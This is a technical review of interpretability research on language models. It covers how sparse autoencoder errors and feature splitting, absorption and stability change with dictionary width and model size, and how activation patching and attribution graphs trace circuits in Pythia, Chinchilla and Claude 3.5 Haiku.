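The widest SAEs, with a million latents, were also probably undertrained. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on 16 billion tokens, about a quarter of what Gao and colleagues' results on GPT-4 imply they needed. Undertraining could explain some of the levelling off, and some of the constant nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found using the same Gemma SAEs.

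### The 150 artificial surfaces

In Gemma, the more curved layers tend to have higher intrinsic dimension, so the effects of curvature and dimension are hard to separate. The Gemma analysis therefore included tests on 150 artificial surfaces in a 128-dimensional space, with the dimension (from 4 to 16) and the amount of bending chosen independently. Thirteen were exactly flat. SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents were trained on each surface, with 32 latents active at a time and the same stopping rule for every width.

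The results matched the picture of patches on a surface. Among the curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions, where 32 latents are too few to follow the curve, intrinsic dimension accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell, and curvature for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, and intrinsic dimension for 23%. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly.

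This shows that curvature can produce a persistent error even when every SAE has trained properly. It doesn't show that curvature is what limits SAEs in Gemma, because the artificial surfaces are smooth and contain none of the sparse, separate features that SAEs are designed to find. Gao and colleagues' explanation, that part of each activation has little structure of any kind, could also be true.

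It also doesn't show that the error would persist in an infinitely wide dictionary. *The Geometric Wall* includes an argument that it would when few latents are active. That seems too strong, because if latents were packed densely enough, one would point arbitrarily close to the direction of any activation. The paper's conclusion claims only that the error shrinks slowly over the widths people can train. The difference hardly matters in practice, because nobody can train a dictionary a million times wider.

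### From the 2B model to the 9B

Both studies measured how the error changes as the dictionary widens, but not how the part of the error that widening doesn't remove changes as the subject model grows. Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary widened in a middle layer of each model, but they didn't test whether it was higher in the 9B model. The geometric study ranked layers by their error floor within each model but didn't compare floors between models.

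In the geometric study, a formula fitted to curvature in the 2B model predicted 92% of the variation in the exponent between layers of the 9B model, and one fitted to the 9B predicted 97% in the 2B. Both figures are within a percentage point of the best that any formula of this kind could achieve. The two models therefore seem to follow the same rule, in which more curved layers benefit less from wider dictionaries. Under this rule, coverage would be worse in larger models if their activations were more curved or had more dimensions, but two models are too few to establish whether this is the case.

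OpenAI's results on the GPT-4 family and Koriagin and colleagues' results on Qwen3 both suggest that total error rises with model size when the number of active latents is fixed. Neither group separated the error due to absent features from nonlinear error. A developer can reduce the increase by training a wider dictionary if it comes mainly from absent features, but would do better to use a different tool if it is mainly nonlinear error.

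Any direct comparison of the two models would also have to account for the dictionary's width relative to the residual stream. A dictionary of 16,384 latents is 7.1 times as wide as the 2B model's residual stream but only 4.6 times as wide as the 9B model's.

### Variance explained and preserved behaviour

Comparing models by the share of variance explained can also mislead. Lieberum and colleagues measured the unexplained variance and the increase in the model's prediction loss when they replaced an activation with its reconstruction. SAEs trained on the residual stream and on the outputs of individual sublayers left similar shares of variance unexplained, but the residual-stream SAEs raised the loss more. The researchers attribute this difference to the residual stream carrying everything that later layers receive, while one sublayer adds only a small part of it.

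The effect of an SAE error depends on its direction as well as its size. In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. According to Engels and colleagues, this gap disappeared in follow-up work that compared SAE errors with changes pointing from one real activation towards another. SAE errors may therefore raise the loss more than random changes do because they lie along directions that the model uses.

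*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a blog post from February 2026, describes a small experiment in which the two measures moved in opposite directions as the subject model grew. The author trained SAEs on the middle layers of three Pythia models, with 8 latents active per token.

| Pythia model | Variance explained | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 81% | 63% |
| 160M | 91% | 67% |
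| 410M | 96% | 73% |

The SAE for the largest model, the 410M, explains nearly all the variance, yet replacing the layer with the SAE's reconstruction did more damage than in the smaller models. The squared error per token was 3.7 times larger than in the 70M model, but the total variance was 18 times larger, so the error was a smaller share of the variance. Almost all the variance in the 410M model's middle layer also lies along a single direction, so an SAE that reconstructs that direction well gets a high score even if it loses much of the information the model needs for its predictions.

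The experiment is much weaker as evidence that larger models are harder to interpret. The uncertainty ranges for the loss overlap, and the larger models start from a lower loss, so the same absolute increase counts as a larger percentage. Each SAE also trained on only 10 million tokens, compared with at least 4 billion for Gemma Scope. With 32 active latents and training ten times as long, the loss rose by 10% in the 70M model and 8% in the 410M model, which reverses the order.

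In the Gemma 2 models, wider dictionaries preserve more of the model's behaviour. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, found that reconstructions from wider Gemma Scope SAEs consistently recovered a larger share of the model's predictive performance, and that automated interpretability scores also rose consistently with width. Widening is therefore still useful even where the nonlinear error stays constant.

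### Five sizes of Gemma 3

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs that are much better suited to comparing model sizes. They cover every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four layers in each model, chosen at similar relative depths, the residual-stream SAEs come in the same four widths (about 16,000 to a million latents) and with the same three sparsity targets (10, 50 and 150 active latents).

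The training method makes the sparsity levels easier to match. The original Gemma Scope penalised every active latent, so L0 depended on the layer and the model. McDougall and colleagues instead penalised the squared difference between L0 and the target. They also fine-tuned a few SAEs to preserve the model's output probabilities as well as its activations. A comparison across sizes should keep those SAEs separate. It should also leave out the Gemma 2 SAEs, since both the models and the training method changed between the two releases.

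Applying Engels and colleagues' split to all five models would test whether the nonlinear error grows with model size. Because each model has SAEs of several widths, a researcher could compare SAEs of the same width and SAEs of similar width relative to the model. The sparsity targets matter just as much. If nonlinear error rose with model size at 50 active latents, but stayed level when the SAEs for larger models used 150, the increase would reflect larger models using more features at once. If it still rose, larger models would contain more that SAEs of this kind can't capture.

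## How features divide as sparse autoencoders grow

Widening a sparse autoencoder (SAE) adds latents and also changes what the existing ones respond to. A concept with one latent in a narrow SAE may have several in a wide one, or a latent that fails to respond to some instances of the concept for no clear reason. People read latents one at a time and tend to treat each as a unit that the model uses. If these units depend on the SAE's width, an SAE that reconstructs the model's activations better may not help people understand the model better.

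### Splitting and absorption

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of characters. A larger SAE had three: one for letters in base64 strings, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Researchers call this feature splitting. Splitting can be informative, since someone who thought of base64 as a single category might never have looked for a separate feature for encoded text.

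Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responds to tokens starting with a capital "L" and another to tokens starting with a lowercase "l". They detected the split with a k-sparse probe on the latents. Adding a second latent raised the probe's F1 score for "starts with L" by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. A split like this does little harm, because anyone who wants the general concept can combine the two latents.

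The same study found a more damaging kind of division. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, latent 6510 seems to respond to tokens that start with "S". It activates on most of them but not on "short", although a linear probe classifies "short" correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activates instead. Its direction overlaps by only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's overlap, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it supplies a similar amount of information about the first letter.

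Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by switching off latent 1085, which damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent did. Switching it off had no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. They call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general feature.

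Sparsity is enough to cause it. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The activation at "short" is f₁ + f₂, because the word always has both features. An SAE can reconstruct it in two ways:

- Two latents with directions f₁ and f₂ are both active at strength 1.
- One latent with direction f₁ + f₂ is active at strength 1. The "starts with S" latent scores each activation by its dot product with f₁ − f₂, which is 1 on other S-words and 0 on "short", so it stays silent.

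Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, but the second uses one latent where the first uses two. In a toy dataset, Chanin and colleagues made the general feature active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, always together with the general one. The sparsity penalty is meant to reduce the sum of the two latents' activations, which averages 0.30 with the first solution and 0.25 with the second. The trained SAE learned the second, even though it had as many latents as true features. Absorption also appeared in a toy SAE that used a TopK rule instead of a penalty, since a latent saved on one feature can represent another.

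*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) precisely distinguishes splitting from absorption. In its model of splitting, the new latents keep the old latent's direction and divide its inputs, so their contributions add up to exactly the old latent's contribution. In absorption, the latent for the specific feature has a new direction that mixes the specific and general features.

### How often absorption happens

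Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on tokens whose first letter a linear probe identified correctly. They counted a token as absorbed if no latent for that letter activated and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. This method underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent is weakened but still active. Even so, they found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active latents.

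*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports absorption rates for a similar first-letter test. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the rate was 22% to 32% of tokens when 20 to 40 latents were active at a time. No TopK SAE with 160 or more active latents had a rate above 2.4%.

In Chanin and colleagues' tests, the first-letter latents of SAEs with many active latents missed fewer words but responded to more words that started with other letters. No SAE matched the linear probe at any sparsity. A probe is therefore the safer detector for a concept that a researcher can name in advance, such as a kind of deception. A latent that seems to track deception could fail to activate on the cases that have their own latents.

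Gaps also become more common outside spelling. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests how reliably a latent activates on new texts similar to those known to activate it. In Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million, and the decline remained after controlling for how often the latents were active. Latents in wide SAEs may have descriptions that sound more precise but fail to activate on more of the texts that fit those descriptions.

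### Moving latents between dictionaries

Some researchers had hoped that a wide enough SAE would find canonical units, a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. Leask and colleagues tested completeness by "stitching", which moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that reduces the reconstruction error when added carries information the smaller SAE lacked, while one that increases the error duplicates information the smaller SAE already represented.

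Researchers compared two SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. They classed a latent in the larger SAE as novel if its direction had an overlap below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller one, because adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error. There were 657 novel latents, including one that responds to the phrase "make sure", and adding them all reduced the error by almost 10%. The remaining 879 mostly covered what the smaller SAE already represented with its 768. At these small widths, most of the added capacity therefore went to new information, and comparatively little went to splitting.

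Some latents in the larger SAE each resembled several latents in the smaller one, which suggests that wide SAEs combine features as well as dividing them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape by activating two of them, while an SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, activates only one. The sparsity objective therefore favours a "blue square" latent even if the model has no such feature.

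To look for latents that combine several features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the directions of 49,152 latents from a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein divided into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with "E". Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

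The researchers conclude that latents in large SAEs are often not atomic. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so the decomposition leaves out much of what distinguishes one latent from another. A model could also have a separate Einstein feature and place it near related features because the overlap helps it generalise, and a meta-SAE would then find the same parts. The experiment shows that latent directions share structure, but not that "Einstein" is only a sum of other features.

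### Different seeds

If there were one correct list of features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find it even with different random seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the latents of such SAEs as closely as possible. They counted a latent as shared if the same partner matched both its encoder and decoder directions, with an overlap of at least 0.7. By this test, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, while two with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

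Absorption is probably not the main reason the SAEs learn different latents. Training for longer and using fewer active latents both tend to increase absorption, but in Pythia both made the SAEs share more of their latents. Many unshared latents had clear descriptions, so a single SAE probably misses some features that are easy to interpret.

Leask and colleagues found much more agreement, with 94% of latents matching between GPT-2 SAEs of the same width. They compared only decoder directions, and their SAEs used the older sparsity penalty, which Paulo and Belrose found more stable than TopK. Because reasonable methods give such different results, any single overlap figure is hard to interpret.

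In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in nearly all of them or almost none. Removing a set of stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents tended to respond to rare surface patterns, such as fragments of words.

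The individual directions of the unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space, so they were not pure noise. Similarly, two maps of a city can cover the same streets with grids at different angles, so that no square on one matches a square on the other. A person who reads these latents one by one would be studying how a particular run happened to divide the region.

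The coordinates of the activations also affect which features an SAE finds. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) gave SAEs the same synthetic data in two coordinate systems, one of which stretched some directions up to 100 times more than others. The average match to the true features was 0.506 with the stretching and 0.913 without it, although both versions contained the same information.

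### Tiling a curved feature

A third way an SAE can use up latents is by splitting features that take a range of values. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in a circle. A wide SAE can divide such a circle into many short arcs, each with its own latent. A person might then mistake one curved feature for dozens of narrow concepts.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask when this "tiling" would stop an SAE from finding rarer features. In their model, the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving a feature n latents reduces its loss to n^(−β). When α is large, frequencies drop off quickly, so learning a rare feature reduces the total loss very little. When β is small, the loss on a curved feature falls slowly as latents are added,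 so each further division still reduces it a little.

The problem arises when β < α. The number of features found by an SAE with N latents then grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With β = 0.05 and α = 0.5, a dictionary ten times wider finds about five times as many features. If β is greater than α, the number of features grows in proportion to the dictionary's width. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

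Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs meet the condition, but most of their evidence suggests they don't. SAEs trained on the surfaces of artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions had a β of roughly 0.05, which is low enough to meet it. But every point on such a surface has the same strength, whereas real features can be strongly or weakly present. When the strength varied too, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, so further tiling had no benefit. The Gemma Scope SAEs also contained few of the nearly identical directions that heavy tiling should produce.

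The value of α is harder to establish. Michaud and colleagues sorted the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by frequency, measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. This inference seems mistaken, because the slope in their model is −(1+α), so the measured slopes would make α negative and the condition impossible to meet. They also speculate that α could be between 0.07 and 0.34, based on how language models' loss falls with size. If α were 0.07 and β were 0.05, the condition would hold, but a dictionary ten times wider would still find 9.6 times as many features.

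### Random baselines

Splitting, absorption and tiling are all ways an SAE can divide real features badly. A more basic worry is that an SAE would produce readable latents from almost anything. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thomas Heap and colleagues in which SAEs trained on transformers with random, untrained parameters still had latents with plausible descriptions.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the SAE and kept the trained model. They ran three controls, mainly on Gemma 2 2B. The first froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, the second froze the encoder at its random starting values, and the third, a "soft-frozen" version, let each decoder direction move only while its overlap with its starting point stayed at 0.8 or more.

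The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones on every measure. They explained 0.79 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for the trained SAEs, and scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90. On a test that edits one fact about a subject while leaving others alone, they matched or beat the trained SAEs. An overlap of 0.8 leaves a lot of room to learn, which helps explain these results. A direction of length 1 can keep that overlap and still have a component of 0.6 along a learned feature, far more than the typical overlap of 0.02 between two random directions in Gemma 2 2B.

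The fully frozen controls are a stricter test, and their results were mixed. Freezing the decoder reduced the variance explained to 0.58 and the editing score from about 0.73 to around 0.6. But the best single latent for a concept such as sentiment still classified examples with 70% accuracy, the same as in the trained SAE. Among 73,728 latents, some will match a concept by chance, and a wider dictionary makes such matches more likely. Tests that pick the best latent can therefore make wide SAEs look better than they are.

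Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data made from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, with the most frequent features recovered first.

The researchers present this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. Gerasimov and colleagues' seed test partly addresses it. Random decoder directions from two seeds would almost never have an overlap of 0.7, so latents that reappear in nearly every run must reflect something in the activations. But the test doesn't resolve the problem Heap and colleagues raise, because even an untrained transformer passes on regularities in the text, and SAEs could reliably find these without capturing anything the model learned in training.

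### Finer concepts or artefacts

Splitting can reveal real distinctions. The novel latents in the stitching experiment reduced the error because they carried missing information, and Gurnee and colleagues found that larger models themselves divide broad features among more specific neurons. But the toy experiments show that a sparsity objective can also produce latents with gaps and combinations that the true features don't have. We can't tell the two cases apart by whether a latent has a clear description, because "short" and "starts with S" both sound like good descriptions of their latents.

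A better test is to change the capital-L latent and the lowercase-l latent separately and compare the effects on later layers. If the effects differ, the split follows a distinction in the model's computation. If they are the same, the SAE has probably divided one feature because doing so reduces the number of active latents. A count of latents doesn't distinguish these cases, so the number of readable latents in a wide SAE is a poor estimate of how many concepts a model has.

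It is unclear whether larger subject models make these problems worse. Paulo and Belrose found less agreement between seeds in larger models, but they also used wider SAEs for those models, and widening the SAE alone reduced agreement in Pythia 160M. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in models with 0.5, 1 and 2 billion parameters, but their SAEs differed too much to compare the rates. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examines latents that respond to a single token, like the one that absorbed "starts with S". Their share in GPT-2 small rose from 0.8% to 1.48% as the SAE became eight times wider. The paper also fits a trend with model size, but from only three models, and calls it "primarily descriptive".

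There are two reasons to expect more absorption in larger models. A model that knows more specific things has more features that imply a general one, each of which could absorb it. If a larger model also uses more features on each token, merging them would further reduce the reconstruction error of an SAE limited to the same number of active latents.

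## Tracing computations in Pythia, Chinchilla and Claude 3.5 Haiku

Probes and SAEs show what a model represents, but not how it uses that information to produce its answers. To learn how, researchers look for the circuit behind a behaviour, then test it by changing parts of the model and measuring the effect on the output.

The parts are usually attention heads and MLPs. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. An MLP is a layer of neurons that processes the information at a single position. Both add their results to the residual stream.

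### Activation patching

Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right continuation is "John". Activation patching uses a pair of prompts like this one:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the output of every head and MLP.
2. Run it on the first prompt again, but replace one component's output with its output on the second prompt.
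3. Measure how far the model's answer moves from "Mary" towards "John".

Researchers often measure the effect of patching in logits, the scores a model gives each token before converting them into probabilities. Suppose the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. If patching one head lowers the difference from 3 to 1, that head accounts for 2 of the 6 points between the prompts.

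A head can affect the answer directly or by passing information to later heads, and ordinary patching measures the combined effect. A variant, path patching, measures the effect along a single route, such as from head A through head B, by holding the other heads at their original values.

Patching one component at a time can be misleading because models often have backup components. If two heads both copy "Mary", and the second head's output grows whenever the first head's output shrinks, patching the first head will barely change the answer.

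Researchers test a whole circuit by replacing the outputs of everything outside it. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is faithful, meaning it is enough to produce the behaviour. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, since it may leave out a backup head that wasn't needed in the test.

### The same method at different sizes of Pythia

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. Besides the John and Mary task, they used three others:

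- finishing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year
- choosing a pronoun that matches a name
- choosing a verb that matches its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are".

On each task, all but the smallest model performed about equally well by the end of training, so differences between their circuits mostly don't reflect differences in skill. Because patching every connection separately would have taken too long, the researchers estimated each connection's importance from gradients and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

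They analysed the John and Mary task in the most detail. Every model from 160 million parameters upwards used much the same method:

1. Early heads detect that "John" appears twice.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) pass this on, which directs later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy the other name, "Mary", to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

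Path patching showed that the heads identified at each step generally accounted for more than half of that step's effect, and for over 70% at the last step. The circuits differed slightly between models. For example, the 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked a type of head that detects repeated words. Still, someone who had worked out how that model did the task would have known what to look for in a model 17 times larger.

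The method also changed less during training than the heads that carried it out. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, but the model's performance held up. Larger models tended to keep the same components for longer.

However, circuits in larger models contained more components. The correlation between model size and the number of heads and MLPs in the circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for both names and verbs, and 0.9 for years. Tigges and colleagues conclude that heads don't necessarily become more specialised as models grow, and that in these circuits more heads take on the same role.

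This is weaker evidence than the finding about the method. The main Pythia series has only six models in this range, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant, and only the correlation for years does. The component counts are also averages over all of training, including the period before a model has learned the task. The 70-million-parameter model has the smallest circuit for the John and Mary task, but it never learns the task.

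Larger models usually also have more components. The smallest of these models has 54 heads and MLPs, and the largest has 1,056. A circuit that grew from 20 components to 100 would therefore go from over a third of the components to less than a tenth. The Pythia models can help separate the effects of parameter count and component count, because the 1-billion-parameter model has only 144 heads and MLPs, while the 410-million-parameter model has 408. The 1-billion-parameter model should have the larger circuits if circuits grow with the number of parameters, and the 410-million-parameter model should if they grow with the number of available components.

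### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Tasks that a tiny model can do may be those with only one obvious method. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) chose a task that only a large model could do. They studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, answers exam questions with options labelled A to D. Chinchilla got 68% right, while versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters got 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing.

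The 7-billion-parameter version scored somewhat higher, 32%, when the researchers tested it on the text of the answer instead of the letter. It seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to match an answer to its label. Both smaller versions also failed on artificial questions that only asked which option contained a given word. The researchers therefore had no smaller circuit to compare with Chinchilla's.

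The researchers calculated how much each component directly raised the score of the correct letter. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, and 45 of these (32 heads and 13 MLPs) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with their outputs from a different question, the model usually gave the correct letter for the other question.

The 45 components are less than 1% of the total, but they carry out only the last stage of the computation. They don't include the components that retrieve the facts, or most of the earlier ones that bring in information about the right answer. Their number can't be compared with the sizes of the Pythia circuits, which cover the whole route from input to output.

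Lieberum and colleagues then tried to explain what the most important heads did. A head computes a vector called a query at the current position and another called a key at each earlier position, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. It then copies information from those positions. Some heads, which the researchers called "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy that letter to the output.

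The researchers could compress the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions. In the clearest example, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. The researchers guessed that the clusters stood for "first item in a list", "second item" and so on. If they did, the compressed heads should work equally well with other labels.

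They worked when the researchers changed the punctuation between options or removed the introduction to the question, but recovered only a third to a half of the loss when the labels were random letters such as O, E, B and P. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. "Nth item in a list" is therefore only part of what these heads represent, and another part seems to be tied to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues wrote a short program to describe a correct letter head, but warned that it left out details likely to matter for unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

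Some of the patching results were also hard to explain. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, perhaps because later components compensated for the change.

The important components of the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla were therefore fairly easy to find but hard to understand. It is unclear how much of this difficulty came from the model's size, because an equally careful test of a small model's heads might have exposed similar gaps.

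### How attribution graphs work

Heads and MLPs are large components that do many unrelated jobs. The latents of a learned dictionary are easier to name, so an alternative is to trace a computation through them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*, and applied it to a small 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. The procedure has five steps.

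**Build a replacement model.** The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reads the residual stream and predicts what the MLPs will output. Its latents at one layer help to predict the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ)·a₁ + W_(2→ℓ)·a₂ + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ)·a_ℓ,

where a₁ holds the activations of the latents at layer 1, and W_(1→ℓ) holds the directions that those latents write to layer ℓ. Swapping these predictions for the real MLP outputs gives the replacement model.

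The replacement model makes mistakes, so the researchers correct it for a single prompt by adding back the difference between the predicted and real MLP outputs. These corrections, called error nodes, influence later parts of the graph, but nothing explains where they come from. The researchers also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position attends to every other, at their values in the original model. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

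With attention fixed, one latent's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by a constant weight. For example, if a "Texas" latent has an activation of 2 and the weight connecting it to a "say Austin" latent is 1.5, it adds 3 to the "say Austin" latent's input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph, keeping only the nodes and connections that most influence the answer. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so a person groups latents with similar roles by hand.

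The graph describes the replacement model, which might reach the same answer as the original model by a different method. The researchers therefore suppress or activate groups of latents in the original model and check whether the results match the graph's predictions.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a range of behaviours in Haiku. For example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

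In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, and latents for the word "capital" activate others that prompt the model to name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming latents activate latents for saying "Austin". The Dallas latents also activate the "Austin" latents directly, so both explanations are partly right.

The tests supported this account. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but barely affected the ones for naming a capital, and Haiku then named the capitals of other states. The researchers found latents for California by running the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones on the original prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

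They also found signs of planning. When Haiku was completing a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", latents for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before it had written the second line. Suppressing latents for "rabbit" and "habit" and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the final word only when done at the line break. The researchers found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked latents for the planned words.

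### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and even these explain only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error nodes are one reason. Ameisen and colleagues measure them with two scores. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from latents or the prompt rather than error nodes, giving more weight to influential nodes. Replacement is the share of the influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt. In one example graph, made with a transcoder of 10 million latents, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61, so error nodes were the source of 39% of the influence on the answer.

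The two scores differ because errors accumulate. If 20% of the input at each step comes from error nodes, 64% is traceable to the prompt after two steps and 33% after five. If larger models use longer chains of reasoning inside the network, more of their computation will go unexplained even if the transcoder is equally accurate at each step.

The transcoder was also less accurate for Haiku. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model, even though it had 30 million latents instead of 10 million and used 235 per token instead of 88. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of size, but OpenAI's results for SAEs on the GPT-4 family point in the same direction.

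Without prompt-specific corrections, the replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original 50% of the time. This test was fairly demanding because the researchers used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

Errors can be worst on the prompts that matter most for safety. Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled letters, but nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how Haiku recognised the request as harmful.

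Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they also can't explain why a head attended to the information it moves, though they can show what that information is. When Haiku was asked in which year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B, it gave the right letter. The graph traced this answer to a latent active on the text after "(B)", but not to anything that explained why Haiku chose 1945. In Chinchilla, where attention heads played a large part in choosing the letter, Lieberum and colleagues had the reverse problem. They could identify the heads that selected a letter but struggled to say what information those heads used.

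*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have also replicated and extended the original work and published their results on Neuronpedia, an interpretability research platform.

A third problem is that the replacement model can respond differently from the original to the same change. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing both models in the same way. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with an overlap of about 0.8, but the differences compounded over further layers. The effects differed even more in size, especially with larger dictionaries. This could become a serious obstacle in larger models, which usually have more layers and seem to need larger dictionaries.

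### Whether computation becomes more distributed

People sometimes claim that computation becomes more distributed as models grow, which could mean that each behaviour uses more components, follows more parallel routes, or takes more steps. The evidence differs for each of these claims.

The component counts in Pythia give some support to the claim that behaviours use more components in larger models. So does the earlier finding that removing one French neuron did 40 times less damage in the largest Pythia model studied than in the smallest. If ten heads contribute equally to a behaviour, patching any one of them removes only a tenth of the effect, so a researcher could easily overlook all ten.

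A behaviour that involves more components isn't necessarily harder to understand, since one description can cover ten heads that all copy names. It would be harder if each head did something different and only the combination produced the answer. This may happen in Chinchilla, where some heads attend mainly to one fixed letter whichever answer is correct. Such a head can't choose the right answer alone, but several together might.

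The most relevant evidence on parallel routes comes from an addition problem, 36 + 59. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku uses one route to estimate the size of the sum and another to work out its last digit, then combines them to get 95. When they suppressed the latents for the final digit of 36, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit. The pattern was clearer in Haiku, but the 18-layer model's graph had the same structure, so the smaller model already used parallel routes, at least for addition.

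The number of routes in a graph also depends on the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all of them. Latents became less general as the transcoder grew. If researchers use larger transcoders for larger models, their graphs may show more routes even when the underlying computation is the same.

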